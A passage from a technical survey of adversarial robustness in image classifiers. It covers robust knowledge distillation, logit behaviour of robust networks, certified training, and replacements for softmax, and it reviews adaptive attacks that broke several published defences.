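| Teacher, hard labels | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Student, KL term on unaltered images only | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Student, ARD's KL term alone | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| Student, RSLAD | 76.47% | 42.38% |

Training students to copy the teacher on unaltered images transferred almost no robustness. The students trained on attacked images were about as robust as the teacher, so soft labels added nothing here. With an attack budget of 2 levels, the KL term in Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.41% to 73.62%.

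Chen and Lee reported larger gains for LTD. For WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, TRADES had 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.08% under AutoAttack, while LTD with a teacher temperature of 5 reached 86.20% and 55.09%. More than half of this 2-point gain in robust accuracy was present at $T=1$, where LTD reached 54.38%, although an ordinary CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs at that temperature are close to hard labels. The TRADES figures appear to come from a public leaderboard, so other differences in training may explain that part of the gain. When Chen and Lee added LTD to AWP, robust accuracy rose from 56.17% to 56.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.86% to 31.13% on CIFAR-100.

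In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-56 into a ResNet-18. They also replaced PGD with their own attack, which gradually shifts weight from correctly classified images to misclassified ones.

| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.33% | 46.63% | 58.59% | 20.85% |
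| ARD | 84.01% | 45.78% | 59.50% | 21.54% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 47.75% | 61.13% | 23.44% |

DARD did better than adversarial training on every measure, by 1.1 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100. The different attack may account for some of the gain. Its source is also unclear because the published formula is essentially the ARD loss, while in the description the teacher labels attacked images as well.

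### What the logits of robust networks contain

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The adversarially trained networks had lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between the two largest logits, with many gaps near zero. Wu and colleagues also found that robust networks were less confident, especially on images they misclassified, and that attacks changed their outputs much less than those of ordinary networks.

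Within a robust network, however, the images with large gaps were the ones that resisted attack. An ordinary network has large gaps on almost all images, yet attacks fool it on every one. Robust networks are therefore less confident overall, but low confidence on a given image does not protect it.

Robust and ordinary networks also differed in which images they classified confidently. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence. On average, 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between a robust and an ordinary network, compared with 1.1% between two robust ones. Robust networks gave higher confidence to images of objects on plain backgrounds. They also ranked the classes they did not predict differently from ordinary networks, and these rankings varied more between images of the same class.

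To find out which of these differences matter, Seguin and colleagues trained students to match a robust teacher's logits on only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then changed the teacher's logits in several ways and trained new students on them. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Logits the student learned from | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
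| Unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, all others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, ordinary teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The teacher had a robust accuracy of 41.5%. Keeping its three highest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and keeping seven of the ten preserved about 99%.

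The third row shows how much the teacher's mistakes contributed. The teacher misclassified about a fifth of the training images, and its highest logit for each of these showed which other class the image resembled. When Seguin and colleagues swapped that logit with the correct class's, they removed the last information about similarity, and the robustness disappeared.

The last row is the clearest evidence about dark knowledge. Its labels were exactly as soft as the robust teacher's, but they assigned the probabilities to classes in an ordinary network's order, and the student gained no robustness. Robustness therefore transfers through the robust network's information about which classes each image resembles, which an ordinary network's dark knowledge cannot replace. Seguin and colleagues concluded that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce robust networks, which fits the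 failures of label smoothing and logit squeezing.

Seguin and colleagues' student reached 30.4%, while Melis and colleagues' student, which also saw only unaltered images, reached 0.52%. The training details may explain the difference. Seguin and colleagues matched logits directly, which gives the losing classes full weight, while Melis and colleagues matched probabilities at $T=1$. Seguin and colleagues also used a teacher from early in training, after 40 of 200 passes through the data. Teachers trained much longer stayed robust but did not produce robust students, probably because their logit gaps on the training images had grown.

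These students got all their robustness from the labels. Students that also train on attacked images depend much less on the labels, so LTD can use soft labels from a teacher that has no robustness.

### Why the most robust teacher can produce a weak student

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and invites adaptive attacks on its entries. Lee and Chung (2025) used several of its leading networks as teachers in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, and last consulted the leaderboard on 2 February 2026. Their strongest CIFAR-10 teacher, a very large WRN-94-16, has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Their CIFAR-100 teacher has 75.22% and 42.66%, respectively.

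Soft labels explain little of the gap with these networks. Chen and Lee's best CIFAR-10 result, 58.19% from a WRN-34-20 with AWP and LTD, was more than 15 points below that of the WRN-94-16. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with hard labels, moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points, about twice the gain from using soft labels on ResNet-18.

The strongest network was a poor teacher. When Lee and Chung distilled it into a ResNet-18 with RSLAD, the student reached 44.07% under AutoAttack. A teacher trained with LTD, whose robust accuracy was only 56.94%, produced a student that reached 52.21%. Teacher size did not explain the pattern, because large teachers of the same family gave very different results.

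The teacher's confidence better explained robust overfitting in the student. The strongest teachers stay almost certain of the correct class even on images that fool the student, so their soft labels are nearly hard, and robust overfitting returns. As Lee and Chung mixed more hard labels into a good teacher's outputs, the student's predictions under attack varied more between training runs on different data, and overfitting increased with this variation.

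They also measured how often an attack on the student affects the teacher. They call an attacked image transferable if the teacher's output for it is at least as close to the teacher's output under a direct attack as to its output for the unaltered image. By this definition, 98% of images were transferable for the LTD teacher and 20% for the WRN-94-16.

Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's output for the attacked version, so images with nearly hard labels have little influence on training. SAAD applies these weights to IGDM, an existing method that also transfers information about the teacher's gradients to the student. The table gives results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The LTD teacher in the last two columns is a larger network, WRN-34-20.

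| Training | WRN-94-16 teacher, unaltered | WRN-94-16 teacher, AutoAttack | LTD teacher, unaltered | LTD teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.63% | 41.66% | 85.57% | 48.78% |
| RSLAD | 84.28% | 44.42% | 84.12% | 50.58% |
| IGDM | 84.75% | 44.94% | 85.31% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% | 85.78% | 52.69% |

Without a teacher, ordinary adversarial training reached 84.27% on unaltered images and 40.85% under AutoAttack, and TRADES reached 82.70% and 46.46%. With WRN-94-16 as the teacher, all the earlier distillation methods in the table did worse than TRADES under attack. The weights added 5.4 points to IGDM with that teacher and only 0.14 with the LTD teacher, so they mainly offset the harm from overconfident labels.

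Early stopping might also have repaired much of it. The 40.85% for ordinary adversarial training is close to what Dong and colleagues measured at the end of training and well below their best value, so these figures probably come from networks that had already overfitted. Lee and Chung report that accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best value by 5.44 points for the RSLAD student and by 0.93 points for the SAAD student. If the reported accuracies come from the end of training, early stopping would shrink SAAD's lead over RSLAD under PGD from about 6 points to less than 2.

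The remaining gain doesn't seem to come from gradient masking, because black-box attacks were less effective than AutoAttack. With another strong teacher, the SAAD student kept 55% to 60% accuracy under three black-box attacks, but 50.35% under AutoAttack.

### Certified robustness

AutoAttack can only show that a network fails on an image, so it may still overestimate robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verification program proves that the network answers correctly under every change within the budget. Gradient masking cannot inflate it, because the proof does not depend on an attack.

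Adversarially trained networks are usually too complicated to verify in a reasonable time. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains networks that are easier to verify by computing a range for every value in the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.2 and 0.4, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.4 and 1.0. After the last layer, the lowest possible logit of the correct class minus the highest possible logit of another class is a guaranteed minimum for the margin between the two classes. The ranges tend to be much wider than necessary, and training on them alone greatly reduces accuracy.

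Melis and colleagues combined the IBP loss with the KL term from ARD in a method called AD-CERT:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

An earlier method, MTL-IBP, has the same form but uses hard labels in the first term, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of soft labels.

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered, hard | Unaltered, soft | Certified, hard | Certified, soft |
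|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 98.85% | 93.90% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 78.82% | 79.21% | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 54.28% | 53.69% | 35.41% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | 35.97% | 40.06% | 27.73% | 28.19% |

Soft labels raised certified accuracy in every row, though never by more than 0.7 points. When Melis and colleagues repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments with the same settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy changed by 0.12 and 0.24 points, so the smaller gains are not much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, a specialised architecture called SortNet still does better, at 40.39%.

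At that budget, the AD-CERT student had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.55% on unaltered images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each.

### When softer labels disable the training attack

Adversarial training needs an attack that works on the current network. Very soft labels can make that attack fail, so the network trains on images that are hardly adversarial. In Chen and Lee's temperature experiment on CIFAR-10, this happened abruptly.

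| Teacher's temperature in LTD | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

At $T=15$, the network's robust accuracy during training was almost 100%, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking and compare it to the enlarged logits in defensive distillation. Small margins are a more likely cause, since the student's own temperature never changed. If an ordinary teacher's margins are around 15, the labels at $T=5$ correspond to margins of 3, which with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of about 69%. At $T=15$ they correspond to margins of 1, or a probability of about 23%. That is close to the heavy label smoothing that made PGD results misleading in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The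 student's accuracy of 94.72% on unaltered images also suggests that it had in effect gone through ordinary training.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the same failure in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. Their method, Mask-AT, adds random noise to each training image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to a budget of 8 brightness levels, and trains on the resulting image with a smoothed label. In the most extreme case, the noise was up to six times the budget, and the label assigned 25% probability to the correct class and about 8% to each of the other nine.

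A ResNet-18 without label smoothing had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with noise of this size. Heavy smoothing raised the measured accuracy to about 75%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed high. Naseer and colleagues call this gain fake robustness.

The training images were also barely adversarial. If the FGSM step equals the full budget, a pixel with noise of more than twice the budget ends up at the same value after clipping, whatever the gradient. About two-thirds of the pixels had noise that large, so the network trained largely on random noise and smoothed labels, the combination that Shafahi and colleagues had tested.

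When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one, most of the inflated accuracy disappeared. They suspect that the same combination of smoothing and one-step training inflated the results of two published defences, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup, which generally pass the masking tests of Athalye and colleagues. But using more attack steps in training is not a complete safeguard. LTD follows TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack, and its students still lost all their robustness when the labels became too soft.

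## Replacing softmax with distances or code words

Most of the methods discussed so far keep softmax as the output layer and change the labels, the temperature or the training loss. Other researchers think softmax is partly responsible for adversarial examples and have replaced it with layers based on distances or code words.

### Why softmax is confident far from its training data

Each logit is the dot product of an image's features and a weight vector, so the boundary between two classes is flat and a class's region can extend forever. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) prove in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* that such a layer assigns every input to the nearest of a set of centroids, all equally far from the origin, which makes each region a cone. Softmax confidence grows as the features move outwards along the cone, however far they are from the centroid.

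Suppose a network has only two features, which are its logits for "cat" and "dog" respectively. The features of training cats cluster around (4, 1) and those of training dogs around (1, 4). The table compares softmax with two outputs based on distance to these centres.

| Features | Softmax, cat | $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, cat | Share of $1/\text{distance}^2$, cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), centre of the cats | 95.3% | 1 | 100% |
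| (4, 2) | 88.1% | 0.37 | 92.9% |
| (2.5, 2.5), halfway to the dogs | 50% | 0.01 | 50% |
| (40, 10), far from everything | almost exactly 100% | 0 | 53.1% |

No training image lies near (40, 10), yet softmax is more confident there than at the centre of the cat images. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) add in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that training encourages features to spread out, because the loss for a hard label keeps falling as the logit gaps grow. In practice, batch normalisation stops the features from growing without limit by rescaling them inside the network.

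The two distance-based outputs always choose the same class as softmax, even though they look more sensible. The squared length of the features cancels when we compare two squared distances, so choosing the nearest centre is also a linear rule. In the example, the boundary lies 2.1 units from the centre of the cats under all three outputs. As with temperature, any gain in robustness has to come from training with the new layer or from a rule that rejects inputs far from every centre.

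### Distance-based layers

A radial basis function depends only on the distance from some point. LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, used such functions in its last layer, and Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, returned to the idea. Their network computes a distance for each class $k$ from the features $f(x)$ and chooses the class with the smallest one:

$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

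The network learns the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$, and $p$ is 1 or 2. Since each class has its own matrix, the boundaries can curve. For an image of class $y$, the training loss is

$$L = d_y(x) + \sum_{j \neq y} \max\big(0,\; \lambda - d_j(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own class, and the second pushes every other class out to a distance of at least $\lambda$. On MNIST the best version classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same network with softmax.

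Habib Zadeh and colleagues then attacked 100 test digits, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes. The distance-based networks could also reject a digit, using a threshold that kept accuracy on unaltered images at 98%. The table gives the average number of wrong classes that an attack could produce per digit.

| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
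| Distances | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| Distances, noise added in training | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Without the added noise, the iterative attack succeeded almost four times as often on the distance-based network as on the softmax one, although it needed larger changes. The iterative attack also did worse than single-step FGSM on the softmax network, when it should have done better. All the attacks used a software package's default settings, which were probably too weak to show which network is harder to fool.

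*Radial Prediction Layers* proposes a simpler layer. Each class has a fixed prototype on its own axis, all equally far from the origin, and the probability of class $k$ falls exponentially with the distance $d_k$ between the network's output and the prototype:

$$p_k = e^{-\beta d_k}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = \beta d_y$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how fast the probability falls. These probabilities need not add up to one, so an unfamiliar image can get a low probability for every class. Networks with this layer were about as accurate on ImageNet as softmax networks and gave low confidence to images from classes left out of training. The only adversarial test used FGSM on MNIST, where accuracy fell more slowly than with softmax.

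FGSM is a poor test of this layer because the loss contains only the distance to the correct prototype, so an attack can increase the loss without moving the features towards another class. In the two-class example, features at (4.5, 0.5) are on the side of the cats' centre that faces away from the dogs. Moving them to (6, −1) makes them four times as far from that centre, but also further from the dogs. An attacker has to aim at a particular wrong class to fool the network reliably.

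In centroid-based tailoring, Hess and colleagues start from a trained network, compute the average features $C_k$ of each class, and train further to bring every image's features close to its class average. The confidence in class $k$ is then

$$\kappa_k(x) = \exp\big(-\|f(x) - C_k\|^2\big)$$

They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an attack that changes a single pixel. The attack's success rate fell from 44–52% to 13–18% on VGG16 and from 33–34% to 5–7% on ResNet18, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Some of this drop probably comes from rejection, since they treat an image as an outlier when its highest confidence is below 0.1 and seem not to count outliers as successful attacks. Their only test with small changes to many pixels was FGSM on MNIST.

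Pang and colleagues tested their method much more thoroughly. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss fixes a centre $\mu_k$ for each class before training. All the centres have length 10, and they point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. The loss is half the squared distance to the correct centre:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - \mu_y\|^2$$

This loss is meant to pack the features of each class densely, so that every training image has many close neighbours from which the network can learn robust behaviour. Pang and colleagues also adapted PGD to the defence by using this loss instead of cross-entropy in the attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 PGD steps, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels. The adversarially trained networks learned from targeted attacks.

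| Training | Unaltered | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | 3.6% | 1% or less |
| Centre loss | 92.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 83.7% | 47.8% | 69.8% |
| Centre loss, adversarial training | 83.0% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

They also ran a gradient-free attack, which left 57% accuracy at first and 37% when it used many more samples for each estimate. Since accuracy fell towards the PGD result but stayed above it, they concluded that the gain did not come from masked gradients. The last two rows raise some doubt about this, because the centre loss raised accuracy by 5.7 points against untargeted attacks but lowered it by 2.8 points against targeted ones. This would be expected if the untargeted attack often pushes features away from every class.

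### A polynomial replacement for softmax

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, trace the overconfidence of softmax to its exponential. They show that softmax gives the same probabilities as comparing Gaussian bell curves centred on the unit vectors $e_i$, which have a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Their replacement, softRmax, swaps each bell curve for an inverse squared distance:

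$$p_i = \frac{\|z - e_i\|^{-2}}{\sum_j \|z - e_j\|^{-2}}$$

A point far from all the unit vectors is almost equally distant from each, so every class gets a probability close to $1/K$. The predicted class is still the one with the largest logit. Training is otherwise unchanged, with a loss on these probabilities.

Wang and Loog give two reasons why this should make a network more robust. First, training pulls the logits towards the unit vectors, so the network has to lower its loss by widening the gap between the classes rather than by enlarging its weights. Second, an attack may push an image further into the region of low confidence without changing its class.

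A two-class example shows how this happens. Logits of (1.5, −0.5) give the first class a probability of 90%, and logits of (3, −2) give it 69%. An attack that moves the logits from the first point to the second raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.37, but it also increases the margin from 2 to 5 and so moves away from the decision boundary. Wang and Loog distinguish this from gradient obfuscation because the loss surface is not unnecessarily rough. But the gradient of a smooth surface can also point the wrong way, and here it points away from adversarial examples that may be close by.

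In a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, Ingendaa (2024) repeated the experiments and added new ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The budgets apply to pixel values rescaled to unit variance, so they are not comparable with those elsewhere.

| Attack | Softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 6.32% | 50.97% |
| BIM, 50 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.57% | 26.28% |
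| Targeted FGSM, white-box, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 12.30% | 50.57% |
| Targeted FGSM, transferred, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 44.09% | 41.18% |

SoftRmax helped only when the attack followed the softRmax network's own gradients. If it had moved the decision boundary further from the images, it should have helped against transferred attacks as well. The transferred attack fooled the softRmax network more often than the white-box attack did, which is one of the five warning signs Athalye and colleagues list. This did not happen on the two simpler datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but softRmax still gave little or no advantage against transferred images there. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, needed smaller changes to fool the softRmax network than the softmax one.

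Ingendaa nevertheless concludes that softRmax does not rely on masked gradients, mainly because its accuracy was still 26.28% after 50 steps of BIM. But accuracy had halved since the tenth step and may still have been falling.

The best evidence for softRmax comes from DeepFool, an attack that works directly on the logits. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed changes about five times as large to fool softRmax as to fool softmax. However, DeepFool uses the slope at the image to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, then steps that far. If training has made the logits nearly flat around the images, it will step too far, so the larger changes don't establish that the boundary moved. PGD with a margin loss on the logits and many restarts would be a better test.

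### Code words and correlated bits

Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, replace the zeros and single 1 of a hard label with a code word, a longer list of bits in which any two classes differ in many places. Engineers use such codes to recover messages after noise has corrupted some of the bits. With bits of $+1$ and $-1$, and $C_k$ as the code word of class $k$, the output is

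$$p_k = \frac{\max\big(\tanh(z)\cdot C_k,\;0\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(\tanh(z)\cdot C_j,\;0\big)}$$

The tanh function maps each logit to a value between −1 and 1, and the product measures how well these values agree with the code word. The network learns to output the code word of the correct class.

Suppose the code word for "cat" is + + + + + + + + and the one for "dog" is + − + − + − + −. They differ in four of the eight bits. The network's output initially matches the code word for "cat" exactly, and an attacker flips some of those four bits.

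| Bits flipped | Agreement with cat | Agreement with dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

The attacker must flip three bits to change the prediction from cat to dog. With hard labels, two classes differ in only two bits, so flipping one of them produces a tie.

But flipping three bits need not be harder than flipping one. Suppose each of the three logits is 4, and the attacker can lower any one of them by 1 for each unit of change to the image. Flipping one bit then takes a change of just over 4. If all three logits respond to the same features, the same change flips all three. If they respond to perpendicular directions in the image, flipping all three takes a change of about $4\sqrt{3} \approx 6.9$ in Euclidean length, which is less than twice the change needed for one.

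Random noise in a communication channel affects each bit independently, but an attacker looks for a change to the input that flips many bits at once. Verma and Swami recognised that correlated errors weaken a code, so they divided the bits among four networks that share no weights. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 0.031.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% |
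| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarially trained, softmax | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The code alone added less than three points. Nearly all of the gain appeared when separate networks produced the bits. This is surprising because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks.

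In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) gave each class a code word of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1. They trained the network to match these code words by minimising the squared error, and it predicted the class with the nearest code word. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the network kept 83.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but only 60.4% under FGSM. FGSM takes a single step and should not beat an iterative attack, so the PGD result is weak evidence of robustness.

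Saito and Roy also designed an attack for their own defence. The standard C&W attack assumes that each logit belongs to a class, which is not true when the logits form a code word, so they replaced the logits in its loss with distances to the code words. This raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 71.5% on MNIST. The remaining failures aren't evidence of robustness either, because the attack places no fixed limit on the size of the change. Code words of 64, 256 and 1,024 numbers gave about the same results as those of 128, which suggests that attackers do not have to overcome each output separately.

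### Adaptive attacks on thirteen defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and got around all of them. Most of the defenders had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They kept each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and put most of their effort into choosing the loss. The original tests had often used a loss that could reach its maximum without producing an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to all the defenders. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

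Three of the thirteen changed the output layer or the wrong-class probabilities. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble with diverse wrong-class probabilities | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

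In the network trained with the centre loss, the largest logit was near 0 and all the others were near −200. This follows from the design, since two centres of length 10 are about 14.9 apart, and 14.9 squared is 222. Softmax saturates completely at such a gap, as it did in defensive distillation, but dividing the logits by a constant in the attack lowered accuracy only to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then removed softmax from the attack and minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn, which fooled the network on almost every image.

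Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper did not analyse adaptive attacks, which is not quite right. Pang and colleagues had used the same distance in their targeted attack and still measured 26.6% accuracy. But Pang and colleagues seem to have aimed at one wrong class per image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine and needed only one to succeed. That difference may explain most of the gap between the two results.

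The error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. This was the first clue that the attack was failing. Verma and Swami had read the same curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell steeply at about that point. The software applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, softmax and then another logarithm, which destroyed the gradients numerically. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used the C&W margin loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They cut it to below 5% by targeting each wrong class from five random starts.

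The third defence works on dark knowledge. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes while agreeing on the correct one. An adversarial image has to end up in some wrong class, so if the networks favour different ones, an image that fools one network should be less likely to fool the rest. The training loss is

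$$L = \sum_m H(y, p_m) - \alpha\,H(\bar p) - \beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2$$

Here $p_m$ is the output of network $m$, $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the networks' combined output, and $\mathrm{Vol}$ is the volume spanned by their vectors of wrong-class probabilities, each scaled to unit length. With three networks, the volume is zero if they all put their wrong-class probability on "dog", and reaches its maximum of 1 if one puts it on "dog", one on "truck" and one on "ship".

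This loss is not designed to mask gradients, and ordinary PGD, when run properly, defeated most of the defence. The original tests had used only ten PGD steps.

| Attack on the diverse ensemble, each change added to the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
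| The same, repeated a few times | 0% |

The last attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Although the networks had learned to disagree about wrong classes on unaltered images, a single small change could still fool the ensemble.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Newer proposals have some of the same problems. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) classifies images by the features in a network's middle layers instead of its last one. With a ResNet-18, this gave 46.1% accuracy on adversarial images, compared with 4.9% for the same network used normally and 50.74% after adversarial training. Images made to fool the last layer may not fool a classifier that uses the middle layers, so the result would show robustness only if the attack targeted the new classifier's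 decisions, using gradients computed through that classifier.

*Soft Learning* (2026) combines several kinds of classifier and claims "partial adversarial immunity" for the combination. Some of these classifiers, such as decision trees, divide the possible inputs into cells and give the same answer everywhere inside a cell, so their gradient there is zero. Under the paper's theorem, the combined answer cannot change if these classifiers hold more than half the weight and agree on the correct class, and the altered input stays in the same cell of each. The last condition assumes most of what needs to be proved about a defence. An attacker can search for the edge of a cell without gradients, and the theorem gives no minimum distance to that edge.

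### Fragile features under a new last layer

Hess and colleagues derived a bound that helps to explain why these replacements fall short. Let $D$ be the distance between the centres of two classes in feature space. Let $L_f$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the features can move for each unit of change to the image. If an image's features lie exactly on the centre of its class, an attacker has to move them at least halfway to the other centre, so the change to the image must satisfy

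$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{D}{2L_f}$$

Placing the centres ten times further apart does not improve robustness if the features also become ten times more sensitive. The last layer sets $D$, but $L_f$ depends on all the layers beneath it. With the centre loss, the attacker has to move the features by at least 7.4 units. A budget of 0.031 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image lets the attacker change the image by at most 1.7 units in Euclidean length. Since the attack succeeded on almost every image, the features must have moved more than four times as far as the pixels.

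Some replacement layers may make the features less sensitive as a side effect. Saito and Roy found that training with squared error instead of cross-entropy lowered an upper bound on the sensitivity of the convolutional layers by up to a factor of three. But Hess and colleagues note that such bounds can greatly exceed the true sensitivity, so lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a less sensitive network.

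The new layers reduce confidence on inputs unlike the training data. In Verma and Swami's experiments on CIFAR-10, a softmax network had less than 90% confidence on 40.4% of random-noise images, while a single network with a 16-bit code did so on 70.0% and the four-network version on 99.9%. This helps with inputs that are unusual by accident, but an attacker can move the features towards the centre of a wrong class, as the attack on the centre loss did. A distance-based layer is most confident there.

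A different last layer can therefore make a network harder to fool only if training with it also makes the earlier layers less sensitive, and none of the losses above requires this directly. Adversarial training does require it, because the network learns from attacked images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, although it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. When Pang and colleagues added their centre loss to adversarial training on untargeted attacks, accuracy rose by 1.1 points under untargeted PGD and 0.7 points under targeted PGD. Nobody appears to have repeated the attack on all nine wrong centres against those networks, so this small gain is uncertain.

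## Letting the network reject an input

Softmax outputs always add up to one, so a network trained only on cats, dogs and trucks must divide all its probability among those three classes, even when the photograph shows a teapot. If the system can reject an input, it doesn't have to classify an adversarial image correctly; it only has to detect that something is wrong. That looks like an easier task, and researchers have tried several ways of making low confidence a reliable reason to reject an input.

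### A yes-or-no output for each class

The simplest change replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, an arrangement called one-vs-rest. Each output $\sigma(z_k)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether the image belongs to class $k$, whatever the other outputs are. The training loss adds up one yes-or-no error per class:

$$L = -\sum_k \Big[y_k \log \sigma(z_k) + (1-y_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_k)\big)\Big]$$

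Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while a sigmoid depends on the logit itself. The table shows the outputs of both for the same cat, dog and truck logits.

| Logits | Softmax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| 4, −3, −5 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 98.2%, 4.7%, 0.7% |
| −4, −11, −13 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 1.8%, 0.002%, 0.0002% |
| 4, 3, −5 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.01% | 98.2%, 95.3%, 0.7% |

The second row subtracts 8 from every logit in the first. Softmax still gives "cat" 99.9%, but all three sigmoids fall below 2%, so a system that requires a sigmoid output of at least 50% would reject the input. In the third row, the sigmoids for both "cat" and "dog" meet this threshold, which is impossible with softmax.

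The largest sigmoid always belongs to the largest logit, so without a threshold the predicted class is the same as with softmax. With a threshold of 50%, an attacker who wants "dog" must raise its logit above zero as well as above the logit for "cat". But an attack can do both at once, and training on unaltered images does not train the network to produce low logits for attacked ones.

### OpenMax and the pattern of related classes

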